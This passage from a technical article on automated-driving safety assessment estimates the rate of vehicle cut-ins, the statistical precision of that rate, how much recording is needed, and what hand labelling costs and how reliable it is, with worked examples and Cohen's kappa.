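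The gap may affect the characteristics of cut-ins as well as their number. Gaps ahead of the Waymo vehicle had a median about 2 m shorter than those ahead of human-driven vehicles, but fewer of them were under 5 m. If a manufacturer changes the following distance in a software update, its old exposure figures may no longer hold.

Weighting can correct some of these biases. Suppose a team records 2 cut-ins an hour in light traffic and 8 an hour in dense traffic, and 70% of its recording is in light traffic. Its overall rate is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 an hour. If its customers do only 40% of their driving in light traffic, the rate for their driving is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6 an hour. This works only if the team has noted the conditions for every hour, including the hours without a cut-in.

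Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann would rather collect the data from customers' cars, because they doubt that a few fixed observation sites can represent traffic as a whole. Sending full recordings by radio would take too much bandwidth and raise privacy problems, so they plan for the car to send a short description of each manoeuvre, with a curve of six coefficients for each stretch of movement. However, the owners of one make of car may not drive like everyone else, and their following distances would affect the cut-ins they encounter.

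### How precise a count is

Even a perfectly representative recording would give an uncertain rate, because the number of cut-ins varies by chance. If cut-ins happen independently at a steady average rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A count of k then has a standard error of about √k, or 1/√k as a fraction of the count.

The count of 297 Dutch cut-ins has a standard error of √297, or 17.2, which is 5.8% of the count. The 95% interval is 297 ± 1.96 × 17.2, or about 263 to 331 cut-ins. Over 63 hours, that is 4.2 to 5.3 an hour.

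By the same formula, estimating the rate to within a fraction r of its value at 95% confidence requires a count of about (1.96/r)².

| Margin at 95% | Cut-ins needed | Hours at 4.7 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 15 | 3 |
| ±20% | 96 | 20 |
| ±10% | 384 | 82 |
| ±5% | 1,537 | 326 |

Halving the margin takes four times as much driving. The CAN Coach trial, with about 16 cut-ins, is near the top of the table. The √k formula is rough for counts this small, and an exact Poisson calculation gives a range of 1.6 to 4.6 cut-ins an hour. This range overlaps slightly with the Dutch interval, so some of the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

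Real cut-ins are not fully independent, which makes these intervals too narrow. A traffic jam can produce several within minutes, and the Dutch drivers all used the same route. If the variance of the counts per drive were twice what the Poisson distribution allows, the Dutch interval would widen to about 4.0 to 5.5. A team can check this by randomly drawing whole drives from its recordings, with repeats allowed, and calculating the rate. Doing this a few thousand times shows how much the rate varies.

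The √k formula is not useful when the count is zero. Suppose a share p of all cut-ins is of some critical kind. The chance that n cut-ins include none of that kind is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So if n cut-ins include none of that kind, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

For a kind of cut-in that never occurred among the 297 Dutch cut-ins, the upper limit on its share of all cut-ins is 1%. At 4.7 cut-ins an hour, it could still happen as often as once every 21 hours. None of the 2,992 highD cut-ins involved a near-collision, so the limit for near-collisions is 0.1%, though only for roads and traffic like those in the recordings.

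### When a distribution has enough data

To simulate cut-ins, engineers need not only the exposure rate, which is a single number, but also the distribution of gaps, speeds and other values. It is less obvious when they have recorded enough driving to estimate that distribution. De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019) treated this as a separate research question in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles* because collecting field data is slow and expensive.

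One approach is to keep adding data until the distribution stops changing. Wang, Liu and Zhao (2017), in *How Much Data is Enough?*, did this for car-following with recordings of 46 drivers in Michigan. They used kernel density estimation, which places a bell curve on each measurement and averages the curves into a smooth density. For n measurements with standard deviation σ, they set the width of each curve to 1.06 × σ × n^(−1/5), so the curves narrow as the data grows.

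They estimated the density from n measurements, then added 2,000 more (200 seconds of driving) and estimated it again. They compared the two estimates using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the integral of f_new × log(f_new/f_old), which is zero if the densities are identical and grows as they become more different. They kept adding 2,000 measurements and repeating the comparison until two successive divergences differed by no more than 0.0001, when they considered the data sufficient. They did this separately for speed, acceleration, distance and relative speed, and took the largest of the four numbers of measurements required.

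The result was about 225 minutes of car-following per driver, with a stated range of 150 to 263. The driver they discuss in detail needed 303 minutes, so the range probably leaves out some outliers. Analysing all four quantities jointly for 21 drivers gave a median of 195 minutes and a range of 130 to 335.

A cut-in campaign would need more than 225 minutes of recorded driving. At ten measurements a second, that time yields 135,000 car-following measurements, but it would yield only about 18 cut-ins at the Dutch rate. Wang and colleagues excluded cut-ins by ending each car-following episode when another vehicle moved into the gap.

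Their stopping rule also has a weakness that matters more for cut-ins. It stops at the first point where the density seems settled, which can happen before any rare event has been recorded. If one cut-in in 1,000 is critical, the density of 300 cut-ins may look stable even though none of them is critical. Wang and colleagues recognise that rare events are a different problem. In the 26 papers they reviewed, studies that modelled driver behaviour used an average of 288 minutes of data, while accident analyses covered about three years.

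The amount of data needed also grows with the number of parameters. With well-chosen bell widths, the average squared error of a kernel density estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4 + d)), where d is the number of parameters. Halving the error takes about 2.4 times the data for one parameter, 3.4 times for three and 5.7 times for six. The Dutch study described each cut-in by three numbers (the gap, the ego vehicle's speed and the speed ratio), which is close to the minimum needed to simulate one.

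*Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (2022) reduces this problem by compressing the parameters with singular value decomposition, which replaces many related measurements with a few combined ones. It then uses bell-shaped (Gaussian) kernels, partly because they make it possible to calculate how complete the data is.

### Coverage and completeness

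A stable distribution can still have gaps. Researchers use "coverage" for the share of a defined list or range that the data fills, and "completeness" for whether anything relevant is missing. Coverage is easier to measure. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from highD and found that coverage could reach 100% under certain conditions, but left completeness to future research. Coverage depends on what the list contains, so motorway recordings can reach 100% on a list of motorway situations.

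Glasmacher, Schuldes and colleagues (2023), in *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently*, measure coverage without a list. They treat each recorded scenario as a point in a space of parameters and draw an ellipse around it to mark the area where they need no further examples. The total area of the ellipses, counting overlaps once, is the part of the space covered so far. At first nearly every new scenario adds area, but later ones mostly fall in areas already covered.

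The covered area therefore grows more slowly as scenarios are added, and they model it as a × (1 − e^(−b·x^c)) for x scenarios. Fitting this curve gives a, the limit that the area approaches. They estimate that 13,599 pairs of speeds from inD, a set of drone recordings of German intersections, cover 81.5% of that limit.

So nearly 14,000 examples failed to cover almost a fifth of a space with only two dimensions. The limit is itself an estimate that depends on the chosen ellipse size, and large ellipses make the fitted curve overstate how complete the data is. Glasmacher and colleagues also shuffled the scenarios before adding them, which helps the fit but hides differences between sites. The curve may flatten because the team's own sites have little new to add, even if a new site would still add a lot. Adding the data one site at a time would show whether this is happening.

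When Glasmacher and colleagues tried the method on about 1.6 million trajectories, the curve did not settle because occasional faulty trajectories kept landing in empty parts of the space. The method cannot distinguish tracking errors from rare events, so someone would have to check the outliers before counting them as coverage.

Another method is based on the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many packets a person must buy to collect every card in a set. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) reports that Hauer and colleagues used it to calculate how many scenarios a dataset needs before it contains every category with a given certainty. For example, if cut-ins fell equally often into each of the Foretellix scheme's 192 cells, filling every cell with 95% certainty would take nearly 1,600 cut-ins, or about 340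 hours of driving at the Dutch rate.

Cut-ins are not spread equally across categories, so the rarest category determines how many must be recorded. If 1 in 1,000 cut-ins belongs to that category, seeing it at least once with 95% certainty takes about 3,000 cut-ins, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. The calculation requires a probability for each category, so someone has to assume a value for any category that nobody has observed. Methods that sort scenarios by predefined tags also miss whatever the tags don't describe.

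*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a framework that compares recordings with maps, weather records, traffic counters and accident databases. If traffic counters show that a third of motorway traffic travels at peak times, but only a tenth of the recorded driving took place then, the team knows to record more at peak times. The paper also warns that such comparisons become unreliable when real-world data is sparse, as it usually is for critical cut-ins.

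### Recording hours for critical cut-ins

Suppose a team wants 100 recorded examples of a critical kind of cut-in, and that one cut-in in 1,000 is of this kind. This share is an assumption. At 4.7 cut-ins an hour, one critical example would appear about every 212 hours, and 100 would take about 21,000 hours. Ten cars that each record for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need just over a year.

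Everything depends on the assumed share:

| Assumed share that is critical | Hours per critical cut-in | Hours for 100 | Cut-ins among which the 100 are found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.1 | 212 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 21 | 2,120 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 212 | 21,200 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,120 | 212,000 | 1,000,000 |

The first row is roughly right if "critical" means that the other vehicle is more than 9% slower, as in the Dutch data. If it means a near-collision, the highD result suggests a share of at most about one in 1,000 on similar roads, and possibly much less.

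These figures are also averages. If one cut-in in 1,000 is critical, a team that records for 212 hours has a 37% chance of capturing no critical cut-ins, and it needs about 640 hours to be 95% sure of capturing at least one. To be 95% sure of capturing at least 100, it needs nearly 25,000 hours. At the lower CAN Coach rate of 2.7 cut-ins an hour, capturing 100 critical cut-ins takes about 37,000 hours on average.

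A hundred examples would give a decent estimate of the rate of critical cut-ins, to within about 20%. Testing by random sampling is slow for the same reason as recording. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning*, note that crashes are so rare that an accurate safety assessment typically takes millions of tests, so testers often use simulations that favour dangerous cases and then weight the results to correct for this.

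That kind of simulation still needs recorded cut-ins for its starting distribution. A team that records 21,000 hours of driving has to find the 100 critical cut-ins among about 100,000 ordinary ones, and time the crossing in every cut-in accurately enough for a program to calculate which are critical.

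## What labelling by hand costs

Hand labelling involves two jobs. The first is drawing boxes and linking them into tracks, which can take more than 1,000 hours of work per hour of video. The second is watching short clips to decide whether each contains a cut-in and when it happens. A first look at a 20-second clip takes perhaps half a minute. The two jobs need separate budgets because a team whose sensors already supply usable tracks can skip most of the first.

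### Drawing and linking boxes

*EMT* (Abdel Madjid, Mebrahtu and colleagues, 2025) describes 57 minutes of dashcam video from the United Arab Emirates, labelled at ten frames a second. Professional annotators spent about 70 hours on each of the 20 clips of up to three minutes, even though software carried boxes forward from frame to frame. That is about 1,400 hours of work, or nearly 1,500 hours per hour of video. They produced 576,374 boxes on 8,842 road users, so on average each box took about 8.7 seconds and each road user's complete track about nine and a half minutes.

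In an older estimate, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2022) wrote in *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* that a car can collect more than 100,000 frames of lidar (laser-scanner) data in a day, while a skilled annotator can label 100 to 1,000 frames a day. Labelling one day of recording would therefore take one person at least 100 days and perhaps 1,000. At the EMT pace, an annotator would label about 195 camera frames in eight hours, which is near the lower end of that range.

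The time per box depends on the kind of box and how many people work on it. In *ToosiCubix* (2025), annotators mark parts of a vehicle, such as the rear left wheel, in a single camera image, and a program fits a 3D box to them. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four public image collections, two of them street scenes, by splitting the job into small tasks. Annotators first marked every object with a point, in three passes because one pass misses some. Two people then worked on each box, and at least 11 said what the object was.

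| Source | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Penquitt and colleagues | Draw or check a 2D box | 6.3–11.6 s |
| Penquitt and colleagues | Have 11 people identify the object | 16.5–21.1 s in total |
| Abdel Madjid and colleagues | Draw, correct and link 2D boxes in video | about 8.7 s per box |
| *ToosiCubix* | Fit a 3D box to a vehicle in one image | 67–70 s |

Each object in the relabelled datasets took roughly 30 to 45 seconds to label, with two people working on its bounding box and 11 on its identity. This time excludes the passes that used points.

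Segal, Kumar and colleagues (2021) found in *Just Label What You Need* that the cost of labelling a scene rises roughly in proportion to the number of road users in it, because most of the time goes on drawing boxes. A team that only wants cut-ins can therefore save time by ignoring most of the traffic. For the car in the motorway example, the specimen instruction calls for about six seconds of track, or 60 boxes at ten frames a second. At 8.7 seconds each, they take about nine minutes. EMT averages about 17 road users per frame, and boxing that many for the same six seconds would take two and a half hours.

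Dataset papers tend to report hours, not money, so estimating costs from these times requires assuming a wage. At $20 an hour including overheads, a box in EMT costs about 5 cents, the track for one cut-in about $2.90, and all 57 minutes of footage about $28,000. A labelling company's quoted price per box does not measure the work directly. It may assume a large order, leave out checking, or count boxes that software filled in between two hand-drawn ones. A buyer comparing quotations should ask for the price of a box that has passed review.

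The number of people who worked on a dataset is a poor guide to the hours it took. For *Towards Visual Query Localization in the 3D World* (2026), 20 people took about eight months to label 2,002 short recordings from a mobile robot. The object of interest was in view for an average of 86 frames per recording. If all 20 had worked full time, each box would have taken about nine minutes, so they almost certainly did not. The division of labour is more informative. Sixteen people labelled and revised, and four checked.

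Programs can now draft the labels. In *CooperScene* (2026), one program proposes 3D boxes in the lidar data, another links them over time, and a third merges the boxes from several viewpoints before people correct them. *SALT* (2025) reports that its semi-automatic tool cut manual time by about 83% compared with a manual tool. But its users were assigning individual lidar points to objects, so the saving may not carry over to drawing boxes, especially where annotators already have some software help, as they did in EMT.

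### Watching clips

For *WorldLens* (2025), ten people rated computer-generated driving videos for realism and other qualities. Each rating took two minutes and eight seconds on average, and the whole job took over 930 hours. Spotting a cut-in is probably quicker than grading realism, but noting exactly when it starts and ends can take longer. Three other studies come closer to labelling cut-ins, but only one reports its working hours.

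Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied moments when drivers took over from driver-assistance systems. They collected 16,446 clips of 20 seconds each, or about 91 hours. A program first flagged clips in which the driver seemed to be turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light, and reviewers then watched clips alongside the speed, steering and other signals. According to the paper, people reviewed all 6,206 clips kept for the main analysis, about 34 hours of footage. They may therefore have labelled far fewer than 16,446 clips by hand. At the *WorldLens* pace, one person would need about 220 hours for the 6,206 clips, or 585 hours for all 16,446.

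As a check, the research team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, but it did not record who the reviewers were, so some may have checked their own work. In a separate review of 749 clips with signs of danger, such as hard braking or a low time-to-collision (TTC), the team found 82 sudden cut-ins, about one for every nine clips.

Schmalfuss, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, collected much more detail from each clip. Their annotators recorded what the ego vehicle and the road users around it did, when each action started and ended, and what caused it. They labelled actions and causes in the first stage and positions in the second. In both stages, a separate pool of workers reviewed the labels against a list of questions. Reviewers could fix small mistakes themselves, but they returned clips with larger mistakes to the original annotator until the clips passed.

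Labelling and reviewing 2,066 clips took about 1,500 hours, and training took another 300. That is about 44 minutes per 20-second clip, or 52 with training. The average is near the bottom of the paper's range of half an hour to two hours per clip, perhaps because the published labels cover only the first stage.

The team also had to find suitable clips. It looked through about 4,000 to find 1,000 in which something unusual happened, then trained a classifier to pick another 1,800 from about 300,000. The finished labels include only 171 lane changes by other road users, some of which may not be cut-ins. That is more than ten hours of work for each lane change. Schmalfuss and colleagues built CASCADE to test how well driving models reason, so a team that needed only cut-ins would be labelling a lot of information it didn't need.

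The third study did look for cut-ins. Shams El Din (2020), in *Statistical modelling of critical cut-ins for the evaluation of autonomous vehicles*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, started with 1,191 crashes and near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. All of them resulted from cut-ins, so the search was already over. Even so, few remained at the end:

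| Step | Events left | Who or what did it |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cut-ins supplied | 1,191 | The American study |
| Suitable road, incident type and manoeuvre | 241 | A filter on codes in the data |
| Suitable after viewing | 86 | The thesis author |
| Labelled | 57 | Five people, including the author |
| Start and end both captured | 26 | A program, from the labelled tracks |

The project excluded 36% of the 241 events as out of scope because the other vehicle was a truck or did not complete its lane change, or because the ego vehicle also changed lanes. It excluded others for poor data because radar data was missing or the other vehicle was hidden, out of frame or too far away.

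All five people labelled the same ten events so that the author could compare their results, which brought the total for the 57 events to 97 rounds of labelling. The licence restricted viewing to secure rooms, and everyone involved had to take a course on handling personal data. A plan to hire part-time annotators fell through, so the three supervisors and a project assistant helped instead. On a small project like this, highly paid people can easily end up doing the labelling.

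### A cost model

The basic cost of watching clips is

clips viewed × hours per clip × hourly wage × number of readers,

plus the wages for training, review and rework. Suppose a team cuts its recordings into 20-second clips, or 180 per hour. Two people watch each clip independently, take 30 seconds each, and earn $20 an hour. Each clip then costs 33 cents and each hour of recording costs $60.

If labellers watch all the footage, the viewing cost per cut-in is $60 divided by the number of cut-ins per hour. If they watch only candidate clips, which a program has flagged as possible cut-ins, the cost is 33 cents divided by the program's precision. The first three rows below use the Dutch rate of 4.7 cut-ins an hour.

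| What people watch | Clips viewed per cut-in found | Viewing cost per cut-in found |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, looking for any cut-in | 38 | $13 |
| Everything, looking for a kind that makes up 1 in 10 | 383 | $128 |
| Everything, looking for a kind that makes up 1 in 1,000 | 38,300 | $12,800 |
| Candidates, precision 0.80 | 1.25 | $0.42 |
| Candidates, precision 0.11 | 9.1 | $3.04 |
| Candidates, precision 0.01 | 100 | $33 |

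Watching every clip is like using a program that flags them all. Its precision is the share of clips that contain a cut-in, here 4.7 in 180, or 2.6%. A program therefore doesn't have to be very precise to save money. Wang and Zhou's danger signs were not designed to find cut-ins and had a precision of only 11% for them, but watching only the clips they flag would still cut the viewing cost per cut-in by three-quarters.

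The American data behind the Chalmers thesis shows how expensive it can be to watch all the recordings. If the 1,191 events are all that the study recorded in its roughly 50 million miles, one occurred every 42,000 miles on average. (The thesis gives a rate of 2.8 per million miles, but its own figures work out at about 24.) At an average speed of 50 km/h, finding one event would mean watching about 1,350 hours of recording, which would cost $81,000.

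Besides viewing, labelling takes time for training and for settling disagreements. The next table covers 100 hours of recording with 470 cut-ins. It compares watching all 18,000 clips with watching the 529 that a program flags if its precision is 0.80 and its recall is 0.90. Six people each receive eight hours of training, and a third reader spends two minutes on each clip that the first two disagree about. Wang and Zhou got the same answer in 79.4% of their relabelled clips, so the table uses assumed disagreement rates of 20% for the flagged clips and 1% for the other clips when people watch them too.

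| | Watching everything | Watching candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing by two readers | 300 h | 9 h |
| Settling disagreements | 9 h | 4 h |
| Noting times and other details, 5 minutes per cut-in | 39 h | 35 h |
| Review, 2 minutes per cut-in | 16 h | 14 h |
| Rework on a fifth of the cut-ins, 5 minutes each | 8 h | 7 h |
| Training | 48 h | 48 h |
| Total | 420 h | 117 h |
| Cost | $8,400 | $2,340 |
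| Cut-ins found | 470 | 423 |
| Cost per cut-in found | $18 | $5.50 |

The five minutes for details is an assumption, but CASCADE offers some support for it. Its 1,500 hours produced about 110,000 values, or one every 49 seconds. At that rate, the six or so values that the specimen instruction requires (three timestamps, two track numbers and a tag) would take about five minutes.

Training is the largest cost when people watch only candidate cut-ins, so the cost per cut-in falls quickly as the project grows. Labellers may also get faster with practice, as people usually did in the *SALT* trials whatever their experience, so the first hours of a pilot can overstate the eventual cost.

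The cost per cut-in found excludes the 47 cut-ins that the program missed. A program with high precision but poor recall looks inexpensive by this measure because nobody spends time on the cut-ins it misses.

However a cut-in is found, recording its details, reviewing the label and reworking it cost about $2.67. At a precision of one in eight, viewing costs about another $2.67 per cut-in. Raising precision from 0.80 to 1.00 saves only 8 cents per cut-in. A tool that halved the time people take to mark each cut-in's start and end would save far more.

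For critical cut-ins, the relevant precision is the share of viewed clips that contain one. If one cut-in in 1,000 is critical, people have to view 1,250 candidate clips and work out the details of 1,000 cut-ins to find it, which costs about $3,100. If a program could first use rough TTC estimates to discard 99% of the ordinary cut-ins, the cost would drop to about $31, provided it kept the critical one.

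Viewing cost rises in proportion to the number of readers. *Minority Reports* (2025) examines when dropping some repeated answers lowers the cost. Its data came from a professional platform that collected 5 to 12 answers to each question about objects in driving images. One of the two datasets had six questions per object, so each object received 30 to 72 answers. That is affordable if each answer takes a second or two, as it did for Penquitt and colleagues. But having 11 people watch every 20-second clip would cost $1.83 per clip, or about $33,000 for 100 hours of recording. It makes more sense to start with two readers and add others only when those two disagree.

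### What drives the cost up

Using several sensors can make labels more accurate, but it also gives people more to check. For *DrivIng* (2026), independent reviewers checked the labels against both lidar data and camera images, in several rounds. *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025), which combines recordings from several vehicles and roadside sensors, needed three cycles of review and correction by a professional company. In *CooperScene*, labels for the same object also have to agree from every viewpoint.

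Sensor recordings can also be out of sync. In the Chalmers project, video and other sensor data started up to a second apart, and the offset differed for each event. In the motorway example, an offset of a full second would change the gap by 10 m. The author could not match the two until the data's supplier provided the correct starting times.

Large trucks and dense traffic often hid smaller vehicles from the roadside sensors in *Towards Vision Zero* (2025), a dataset of motorway accidents. The team used tracking software to follow the hidden vehicles. Rolled-over vehicles were also hard to label, so they simplified the labelling instructions by leaving out how far each vehicle was tilted.

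Close cut-ins have a similar problem, because a car that starts almost alongside the ego vehicle is outside the view of a forward-facing camera. The American study had coded 653 of the 1,191 events as sideswipes, in which the other car was mostly in this position. The thesis had to leave them all out because neither the front camera nor the front radar could capture the start of the manoeuvre. Some of the most dangerous cut-ins were therefore impossible to label.

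A labeller can often see at a glance that a car has cut in, but must step back and forth through the frames to find exactly when it started to move over. In the cost model, this is the main reason labelling the details takes ten times as long as a first look. Extra effort does not always make it possible to find the exact start or end. In the Chalmers events, cars often began to move over about 40 m ahead, where they were too small in the image to box accurately, and some recordings ended before the car had settled in its lane.

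Changing the definition of a cut-in can mean repeating most of the labelling. Suppose the team with 100 hours of recording labels only cut-ins with a headway under 2 s, then decides to include those up to 5 s. The cut-ins with longer headways are among thousands of clips marked "no cut-in", so two people have to watch nearly all the clips again, which costs about $6,000.

Recording the reason for rejecting a clip saves work if the selection criteria change later. The Chalmers tool let annotators write down a reason for each event they excluded, so a later project that wanted trucks could go straight to the events excluded for involving them.

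## How hand-made labels go wrong and how to measure it

The cost model includes hours for review and rework, but how well those hours are spent depends on which errors people make. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) asked about these errors in 19 interviews with 20 experts who order, make and use labels for driving systems. The experts came from six companies and four research institutes in Europe. The researchers sorted 18 recurring problems into three groups.

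| Group | Problems |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes, no feedback loop, privacy omissions, missing edge cases, selection bias, unsynchronised sensors |
| Accuracy | Wrong class, badly drawn boxes, wrong level of detail, insufficient guidance, bias |
| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators, ambiguous instructions, annotators who don't know the purpose, misaligned hand-offs, limited review and logging, no shared standards, mismatches between sensors |

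Several items on this list are causes of errors rather than errors themselves. Nobody can identify "insufficient guidance" from a label alone, and the same vague rule could produce a wrong class, a bad box and a disagreement. The list is therefore more useful for checking a labelling process than for counting mistakes. The four practitioners who reviewed it also saw it this way, and one compared it to the catalogues of failure modes that safety engineers use.

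The list also doesn't show how often labels are wrong. Saeeda and colleagues started with 64 codes (short descriptions of problems) and dropped those that came up three times or fewer, which could have removed a rare but serious error.

### From customer to annotator and back

A carmaker often buys its perception system from a supplier, which may pay another company to label the data. One researcher told Saeeda and colleagues that the carmaker's requirements can be incomplete or altered by the time they reach the annotators. A machine-learning expert said that annotators often don't know what the labels are for and say they could label better if they knew. Keeping the work in-house doesn't necessarily help, because teams may pass on details in meetings and never write them down.

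Suppose a carmaker wants every cut-in with a headway of up to 5 s labelled so that it can estimate exposure. Its supplier shortens this to "cut-ins close ahead", and the annotators skip the distant ones. The labels may all follow the rule the annotators received, but the carmaker's exposure estimate will be too low. If the carmaker notices, it still needs a way to tell the annotators. A quality expert described the lack of such a feedback loop as the most striking gap in the process, because it lets people repeat the same mistake from batch to batch.

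In a companion study, *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) looked at the requirements themselves and found five main difficulties: gaps in edge cases, ambiguity, changing requirements, inconsistency and limited resources. Gaps in edge cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews. The two papers list the same interviewees, so the second adds detail but does not independently confirm the first.

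Some of the advice conflicts. One interviewee said that guidelines can't be concise and also cover every detail, while another objected to making annotators read 140 pages. A short rulebook with a growing list of decided cases is probably the best compromise.

Tight budgets make labelling errors harder to catch. One interviewee said that manual checks had fallen from 10% of the labels to 5%. If five labels in a batch identify the wrong vehicle, a random 10% check has a 41% chance of finding at least one of them, and a 5% check has a 23% chance. Another interviewee estimated that fixing errors caused by tight budgets costs three times as much as labelling properly in the first place. This is one person's estimate, but it would raise the rework on candidate clips in the cost model from 7 hours to about 21.

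### What the errors do to a cut-in

**Missed events.** The clearest miss rates are for objects rather than manoeuvres. Experts who checked samples of street images for Penquitt and colleagues found that the original labels had missed 11.1% of the visible objects in Cityscapes and 41.5% in KITTI, two widely used datasets. The KITTI figure is inflated because it includes areas that the original annotators had deliberately marked as "don't care". After the three-pass relabelling, 3.8% of objects were still missing in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI.

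Most of the missed objects were small or hard to identify. Those that were at least 40 pixels high and that the new annotators identified with high confidence amounted to 3.6% of the original labels in Cityscapes and 2.4% in KITTI. Annotators are therefore less likely to miss a car as it cuts in than a few seconds earlier, when it is further away. If they draw the first box late, the labels can omit the start of the manoeuvre but still include the cut-in itself.

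**The wrong vehicle.** An annotator can label the right manoeuvre at the right time but assign it to the wrong track. Suppose another car is driving 30 m further ahead than the one in the motorway example, at the same speed. If the annotator picks that car, the program calculates a gap of 50 m instead of 20 m and a TTC of 5 s instead of 2 s, so a critical cut-in looks harmless.

*AgenticConflictLens* (Khalili, Moshfeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches traffic-camera video for conflicts between road users. For each conflict, it records the time interval, the two road users involved and the type of conflict. If two annotators record cut-ins in the same way, a team can compare the annotators' choice of vehicle separately from their timing.

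Hand-made labels can have **the wrong start or end**. Bao, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Fine-Grained Ego-Vehicle Action Recognition from Driving Video*, combined labels from seven driving datasets and found that the boundaries of an action could differ by up to several seconds, depending on what the labels were based on. For most hand-labelled events, they cut half a second from each end and ignored the removed frames in training. This is sensible for training a classifier, which needs only the middle of the manoeuvre, but it doesn't correct the start or end times, so it doesn't help someone who needs the exact moment of crossing.

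The researchers audited their finished labels for sideways manoeuvres and found 268 of 271 correct, including all 31 lane changes. That is a good result, but the reviewers could see the label they were judging, and automatic checks had already removed 1,747 inconsistent segments. The reviewers also checked only whether the type of action was right, and all the actions were the ego vehicle's own. With only 31 lane changes checked, the error rate for lane changes could still be nearly 10% by the 3/n rule.

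**Inconsistent borderline cases.** Two annotators can label the same abandoned lane change differently, and one annotator can label it differently on different days. This is likely to happen more often when a label depends more on personal judgement. In *DriveDNA* (2026), a dataset about driving style, a person checked 240 labels that a program had assigned, such as "hard braking" or "large headway". Excluding cases where the checker was unsure, they judged 93% of the labels correct. The figure was 100% for slowing down before a curve but 84% for "large headway", which also had the most unsure answers. This supports recording the gap between vehicles and using a program to determine whether it is dangerous.

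**Errors in the boxes.** A scenario can be labelled correctly and still have wrong parameters if the boxes are in the wrong place. A rotating laser scanner typically takes 100 ms to sweep the scene, and a car at 30 m/s moves 3 m in that time. If the annotator fits the box to points recorded at one moment in the sweep but the file's timestamp is for another, the box will be ahead of or behind the car's position at that timestamp.

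*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in box position by fitting a physically possible path to each vehicle and comparing it with the original boxes. In ten sequences from each of three datasets, some boxes were up to 2.5 m out. Depending on the dataset, the standard deviation of the error was 0.45 to 0.85 m along the direction of travel and 0.18 to 0.40 m sideways. The error grew with speed and was no smaller for nearby vehicles. These figures depend on the fitted paths being right, and the sequences from one dataset were its fastest.

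For cut-ins, the sideways error matters more than the error along the road, even though it is smaller. In the motorway example, a 0.85 m error along the road changes the 20 m gap by the same amount and the TTC by less than 0.1 s. But the car moves sideways at only 1.17 m/s, so a 0.40 m sideways error shifts the apparent crossing time by 0.34 s, during which the gap shrinks by 3.4 m. A team that wants accurate crossing times should therefore focus on the vehicle's position relative to the lane marking.

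Boxes can also jitter, or jump slightly from frame to frame. Suppose the sideways position has a random error of 5 cm in each frame, at ten frames a second. A speed calculated from two neighbouring frames then has an error of about √2 × 0.05 / 0.1, or 0.7 m/s. The specimen instruction sets the start at the last moment before the crossing when the sideways speed was below 0.15 m/s. With this much jitter, the calculated speed would fall below that limit in about one frame in 14 while the car was steadily moving over, so the program would often put the start too late. Comparing positions a second apart reduces the error to 0.07 m/s but makes the timing of the start less precise.

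### Why 99% agreement can be poor

A common way to check labels is to have two people label the same clips and count how often they agree. This is misleading when the event is rare. Suppose two people each mark 100 of 10,000 clips as cut-ins, and they have 50 of those clips in common. They agree on 99% of all the clips, even though each person marked only half of the clips that the other marked as cut-ins.

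| | B marks a cut-in | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks a cut-in | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A does not | 50 | 9,850 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The two annotators agree on 9,900 of the 10,000 clips, or 99%, but in 9,850 of those neither marks a cut-in. Both mark one in the other 50, which is only half of the cut-ins each annotator marks.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by asking how much two people would agree if they marked clips at random, each at their own usual rate. Here both would mark a given clip with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and neither would mark it with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is the sum of these, 0.9802. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the two people actually achieve. If p_o is the observed agreement, then

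κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) = 0.0098 / 0.0198 ≈ 0.49.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Adding uneventful clips raises raw agreement but has little effect on kappa. If the same two people had watched 1,000 clips, with the same 100 marks each and 50 in common, they would have agreed on 90% of the clips, with a kappa of 0.44. With 100,000 clips, raw agreement would be 99.9% and kappa 0.50.

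High raw agreement is stronger evidence of reliable labels when the two answers are about equally common. In *ChildGaze* (2026), a dataset of children's behaviour, two annotators agreed on whether a child was collaborating in 93.2% of 1,418 cases. Each answered yes about half the time, so chance agreement was only 50% and kappa was 0.86. Their labels were far more reliable than those in the cut-in example, despite lower raw agreement.

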